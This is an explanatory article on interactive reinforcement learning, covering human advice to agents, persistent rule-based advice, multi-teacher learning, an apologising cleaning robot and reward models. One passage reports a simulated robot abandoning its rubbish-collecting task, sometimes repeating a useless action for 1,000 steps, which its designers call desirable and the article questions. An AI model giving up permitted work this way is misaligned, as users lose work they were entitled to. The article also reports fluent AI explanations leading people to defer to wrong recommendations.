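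Conversational explanation has advanced mainly outside reinforcement learning. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents a system that can discuss an AI model's explanations in free-form dialogue, but describes such practical work as still in its early stages. For *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), researchers recruited 131 people to try explanations of automated planning, 66 of whom used a version with a large language model.

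Language models could make a robot's explanations much easier to follow, but also more persuasive when they are wrong. The 2026 critique of explainable AI cites a study in neuroradiology in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to incorrect recommendations. In the model that Dazeley and his co-authors propose, the conversation ends when the listener is satisfied, and a convincing wrong answer can satisfy them just as well as a correct one. A meta-explanation might expose the mistake, but the listener would need a reason to ask for it.

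## How does human advice change what an agent learns and aims at?

Explanations pass information from a robot to a person, whereas in interactive reinforcement learning a trainer gives the agent information while it is still learning. The trainer can judge an action the agent has already taken (*evaluative advice*) or recommend the next one (*informative advice*).

Suppose the robot in the six rooms is in room 1, where the left door leads out of the level. If it goes left, a trainer giving evaluative advice can press a "no" key. The robot then subtracts 1 from the reward it received and corrects its Q-value in the usual way. A trainer giving informative advice tells the robot to go right before it chooses a door. The robot obeys, receives whatever reward follows, and corrects its Q-value from that reward alone.

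Evaluative advice changes the reward itself, so a trainer who keeps misjudging the agent's actions can change what the agent aims at. Informative advice changes only which actions the agent tries. A bad recommendation wastes time, but the agent can still learn from the designer's reward that the action is poor, provided it is free to try others.

### A trial with 20 students

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first released in 2020), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues compared how well people give evaluative and informative advice. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning and had ten give each kind.

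The task was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build speed. The car loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the top. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, and the researchers explained this to the students beforehand. At each step, the students had half a second to press a key. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

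In the follow-up paper by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), students gave informative advice on 47.3% of the steps and evaluative advice on 26.9%. The informative advice was correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the evaluative advice.

The gap in accuracy is much too large to be due to chance. The evidence that students gave informative advice more often is weaker, because the difference in the share of steps had a p-value of 0.11. The researchers counted this as significant by setting the threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. That threshold is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons, so they may well have chosen it after seeing the results.

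Students who had just heard the solution were no better than chance at judging actions. The researchers suspect that delay was the cause. Pressing "left" slightly late is probably still good advice, because the car needs to accelerate in the same direction for many steps. But a late "no" may count against a good action that the agent has since switched to. Part of the advantage of informative advice may therefore be specific to Mountain Car, since in the six rooms a late "go right" could send the robot through the wrong door.

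The evaluative group's judgements were also mostly positive (66%), and Bignold and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same tendency. In Mountain Car, a "yes" adds 1 point, which cancels the penalty for the step, so an agent praised at every step loses no points by taking longer to reach the top.

### What makes a good teacher

An artificial trainer can be another agent that has already learned the task. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2018), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found that the agent that collects the most reward is not necessarily a good trainer. They trained 100 agents on a task with a short path and a long path. The agents that specialised in the short path collected the most reward, but some of them had never visited part of the task and so had no experience of it to draw on. "Polymath" agents, which had spread their visits more evenly, made better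 trainers.

### Advice that the agent keeps

In the student trial, the agent used each piece of advice once and discarded it, so the student had to repeat the advice if the car came back to the same position at the same speed. The 2021 paper introduces *persistent advice*, which the agent stores and reuses.

The simpler way to store advice is a table with one entry for each state in which the trainer has given it. The other way is to store rules, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", which can cover many states at once. A method called ripple-down rules arranges these rules in a tree. The agent stores each rule with its recommended action and the situation in which the trainer gave it. When the trainer disagrees with what the agent is about to do, the agent shows how the present situation differs from the stored one. The trainer picks a difference that matters and makes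 it the condition of a new rule. The new rule goes below the old one in the tree and refines it, so the trainer can correct one case without knowing the rest of the tree.

An agent that stores advice also stores any mistakes in it. One that always followed its stored advice did well for the first few episodes, but as wrong advice accumulated, it could no longer build up enough speed to leave the valley. Bignold and colleagues therefore made the agent rely less on stored advice over time. It always follows new advice when the trainer gives it. When it returns to a state covered by stored advice, it follows that advice 80% of the time at first, and this probability falls by 5% with each episode. Otherwise it uses its own Q-values, with some exploration. Good advice still helps because it has already shaped the Q-values, while bad advice gradually loses its influence.

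All the trainers in these experiments were simulated. The "realistic" ones gave advice with the accuracy and frequency measured in the student trial. When the trainer gave realistic informative advice, the agent that stored the advice learned the task almost immediately, while the agent that discarded it learned more slowly, though still faster than without help. The trainer gave an average of 255 pieces of advice per experiment to the first agent and 134,590 to the second. At half a second per step, a person would have had to watch the second agent for about 40 hours.

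Part of this saving comes from how the researchers programmed the trainers. The trainer for the agent that stored advice never advised twice on the same state, so with 400 states it could give advice at most 400 times. The other trainer kept advising at the same rate long after its agent had learned the task, whereas the students stopped when they thought the agent had learned it. A fairer comparison would let both trainers stop once their agents no longer needed advice.

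An agent that stored realistic evaluative advice learned faster than one with no help, although more than half of the advice was wrong. Fading explains why the bad advice did no lasting harm, but not why the advice helped. When the simulated trainers were half as accurate as the students, storing advice no longer helped. Neither evaluative agent solved the task. The agent that stored informative advice did worse than the one that discarded it, because it repeated the mistakes in the advice.

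Rules reduced the trainer's work much further. In Mountain Car, a trainer who knew the full solution gave 2 rules instead of 254 recommendations, and the agents performed about equally well. But when trainers knew only what to do at the bottom of the valley, both kinds of agent ended up worse than an agent with no trainer, probably because they relied on the advice for too long. In a simulated driving task, 2 rules replaced 232 recommendations. These rules covered only how to avoid obstacles, not how to drive fast, but the agent still did better than one without advice.

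Writing a rule probably takes more thought than pressing a key, but Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people need to write one. Mountain Car also suits rules unusually well because its whole solution fits into two lines.

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so it may never be in exactly the same state twice, and stored advice is little use unless it also covers similar states. Bignold and colleagues divided position and speed into 20 intervals each. Cruz's UNSW publication list includes two extensions to harder settings. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2023) applied persistent advice to robotic tasks with deep reinforcement learning, and Millán-Arias and colleagues (2021) developed an interactive method for continuous tasks.

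### Five teachers and a "conservative" student

An agent with several teachers also has to decide whose advice to follow. Mesto and Cruz (2025) studied this in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, using a simulated grid in which a student with five artificial teachers had to reach a goal.

In Mesto and Cruz's first experiment, the goal moved every ten episodes, and each teacher was an expert on one of its five positions. The program always matched the student with the right expert. Without teachers, the student reached the goal in 18.1% of episodes. With teachers who were always available and always right, it succeeded in 85%. When teachers were available 60% of the time and right 60% of the time, it succeeded in 52.3%. Mesto and Cruz report that help failed when teachers were available less than 60% of the time or right less than 60% of the time.

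This threshold depends a lot on what counts as wrong advice. Teachers who made a mistake always recommended the worst possible action, which in an open grid usually means a step directly away from the goal. For every 100 steps, a student that follows every recommendation ends up 20 squares closer to the goal if 60% are right, and 20 squares farther away if only 40% are. Advice should therefore stop helping somewhere near 50% accuracy, but the experiment tested no value between 40% and 60%. People who are unsure rarely give the worst possible advice, so a robot with human teachers might tolerate more mistakes. The student also had to follow any advice it received, so when teachers were always available, its success rate reflected the quality of the advice more than anything it had learned.

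The second experiment kept the goal in one place. The teachers had all learned to reach it, but with different rewards.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | +100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | +10 | −1 |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 |

The student chose the "conservative" teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49%. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as caution that emerged without anyone programming it, and suggest it could help protect robots from risky strategies.

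The experiment gives little support for this reading. The student picked the teacher with the highest total reward so far, so it did not weigh risk. The paper describes no hazards in the grid, only a penalty for each step and a time limit. The shortest route is the best one under all five sets of rewards, so the rewards gave the high-reward teacher no incentive to recommend anything more dangerous than the conservative teacher did.

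Mesto and Cruz attribute the preference to the small step penalty. Early on, when the student mostly fails, a teacher with a small penalty loses fewer points. The student then chooses that teacher more often, which gives the teacher more chances to add to its total. This lock-in is plausible because the rule uses totals instead of averages. A teacher with a few early successes can stay ahead of a better teacher whom the student has hardly tried.

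But the low-penalty teacher should have benefited more. Its step penalty was five times smaller than the conservative teacher's, and its reward at the goal was twice as large. After 20 steps without reaching the goal, the low-penalty teacher would have lost 0.2 points and the conservative teacher 1 point. If both had then reached the goal, the low-penalty teacher would have totalled 9.8 points and the conservative teacher 4. Yet the student chose the low-penalty, balanced and high-penalty teachers a combined 5.35% of the time.

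Luck in the early episodes does not fully explain the preference either, because it would have favoured different teachers in different runs, and the preference appeared in 24 of the 25 settings. Besides having different rewards, each teacher had trained from its own starting square and with its own rate of exploration. If the paper lists these rates in the same order as the teachers, the conservative teacher had explored the most and may simply have been the polymath of the group. Researchers could check this by giving each set of rewards to several teachers with different training and making the student try every teacher before it chooses.

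An agent that combines its teachers' opinions can also do badly. In *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026), four expert teachers guided an agent in a grid where the goal kept changing. The voting methods that produced the most agreement led to success 32.3% of the time, against 34.5% when the agent picked a teacher at random. That difference is only about two percentage points, and the correlation between disagreement and success was weak (0.277). Votes weighted by confidence gave too much influence to teachers who were sure about an outdated goal. The result is still a useful warning about robots that learn from people, because people's instructions also go out of date.

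### An agent that apologises

The advice described so far helps an agent reach a goal that its designer has fixed, but feedback can also change which goals the agent puts first. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) designed an agent to do this through an Act–Assess–Apologise cycle. The agent acts, then checks whether the user is upset and whether its own recent action could be the cause. If both are true, it apologises and changes its priorities.

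Their example is a simulated robot that collects rubbish in a living room. Its two side objectives are to avoid leaving a table out of place and to avoid running over the cat's tail. The researchers arranged the room so that the robot cannot collect the rubbish and meet both side objectives. It therefore has to find out which one this user cares about.

The robot first learns how its actions affect each objective separately. It then chooses actions using a threshold for each objective, and tries to reach all the thresholds before it improves anything further. A very low threshold is always met, so setting one turns off that objective's priority. If the robot runs over the cat's tail and the user gets upset, the robot acknowledges what it did, says it will try not to do it again, and raises the threshold for the cat. This requires no new training, because the Q-values stay the same and the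 robot only switches to a different policy it has already learned.

The researchers tested this in two versions of the room. In one of them, with a user who cared only about the cat, the robot usually apologised once and then left the cat alone, but it now left the table out of place, which this user didn't mind. With a user who cared about both, it kept the table in order but ran over the cat's tail and apologised in all 800 episodes. The researchers programmed it to say in such cases that it could not improve further.

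In the other version, the robot had not learned the longer route that would have kept the table in place. With a user who cared about the table, it often met the user's wish by giving up on the rubbish, sometimes repeating a useless action for 1,000 steps. Harland and colleagues think it is desirable for an agent to abandon its task when the harm would be serious. That makes sense for a dangerous machine, but a user who just wants the table put back would probably think the robot was broken. With a user who cared only about the cat, the robot's apologies in this room were accurate only 8% to 29% of the time, depending on its initial priorities.

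The users were simulated, the robot could read their mood perfectly, and only its behaviour ever upset them. A real robot would have to recognise annoyance from a face or voice and work out whether it was to blame. The experiment also did not test whether the apologies restored anyone's trust.

The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can produce only rote apologies, which look sincere but cannot serve the important functions of human ones. Harland's robot at least connects its apology to a change in behaviour, which is the part that matters most to the cat. But when the robot has no better policy to switch to, its apology is as empty as the philosophers claim.

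### Different users, different priorities

In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland and colleagues (2024) propose a more general version of this approach for users whose preferences differ or change over time. The agent learns a range of policies in advance, each balancing the objectives differently, and switches between them according to how the user reacts. The paper does not test the proposal experimentally, and the approach can adjust only objectives that the designer thought to include.

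Developers of language models usually handle preferences differently. They train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026), in *Themis*, use the same method for game-playing agents. If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of a and clip B a total of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

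P(A preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices. A reward model is another way to store advice, and it generalises to situations that nobody has judged. But it usually merges many people's preferences into one score before anyone uses the system, while Harland's agents keep the objectives separate and adjust to one person during use. Separate objectives make it easier to see what has changed, but someone has to define them first, which is feasible for a living room but much harder for everything a chatbot might be asked. Some work on language models has moved closer to Harland's approach. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that learns a small set of shared reward components and gives each person their own weights. These personal reward models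 vote on the system's outputs, and developers can refit the weights as people's values change, without repeating the compute-intensive training.

Themis, an open-source system, also combines feedback with explanation. Before trainers choose the better of two clips, it can show them an explanation alongside each one, for instance by highlighting what influenced the agent. In three Atari games, agents trained with its reward models generally matched or outperformed agents trained on the games' real scores. Chouliaras and colleagues report that adding explanations did not change these results but made the experiments take longer. This was expected because the trainers were programs that always chose the clip with the higher score, regardless of any explanation. Researchers can use Themis to test whether explanations help people give better feedback, which is still an open question.
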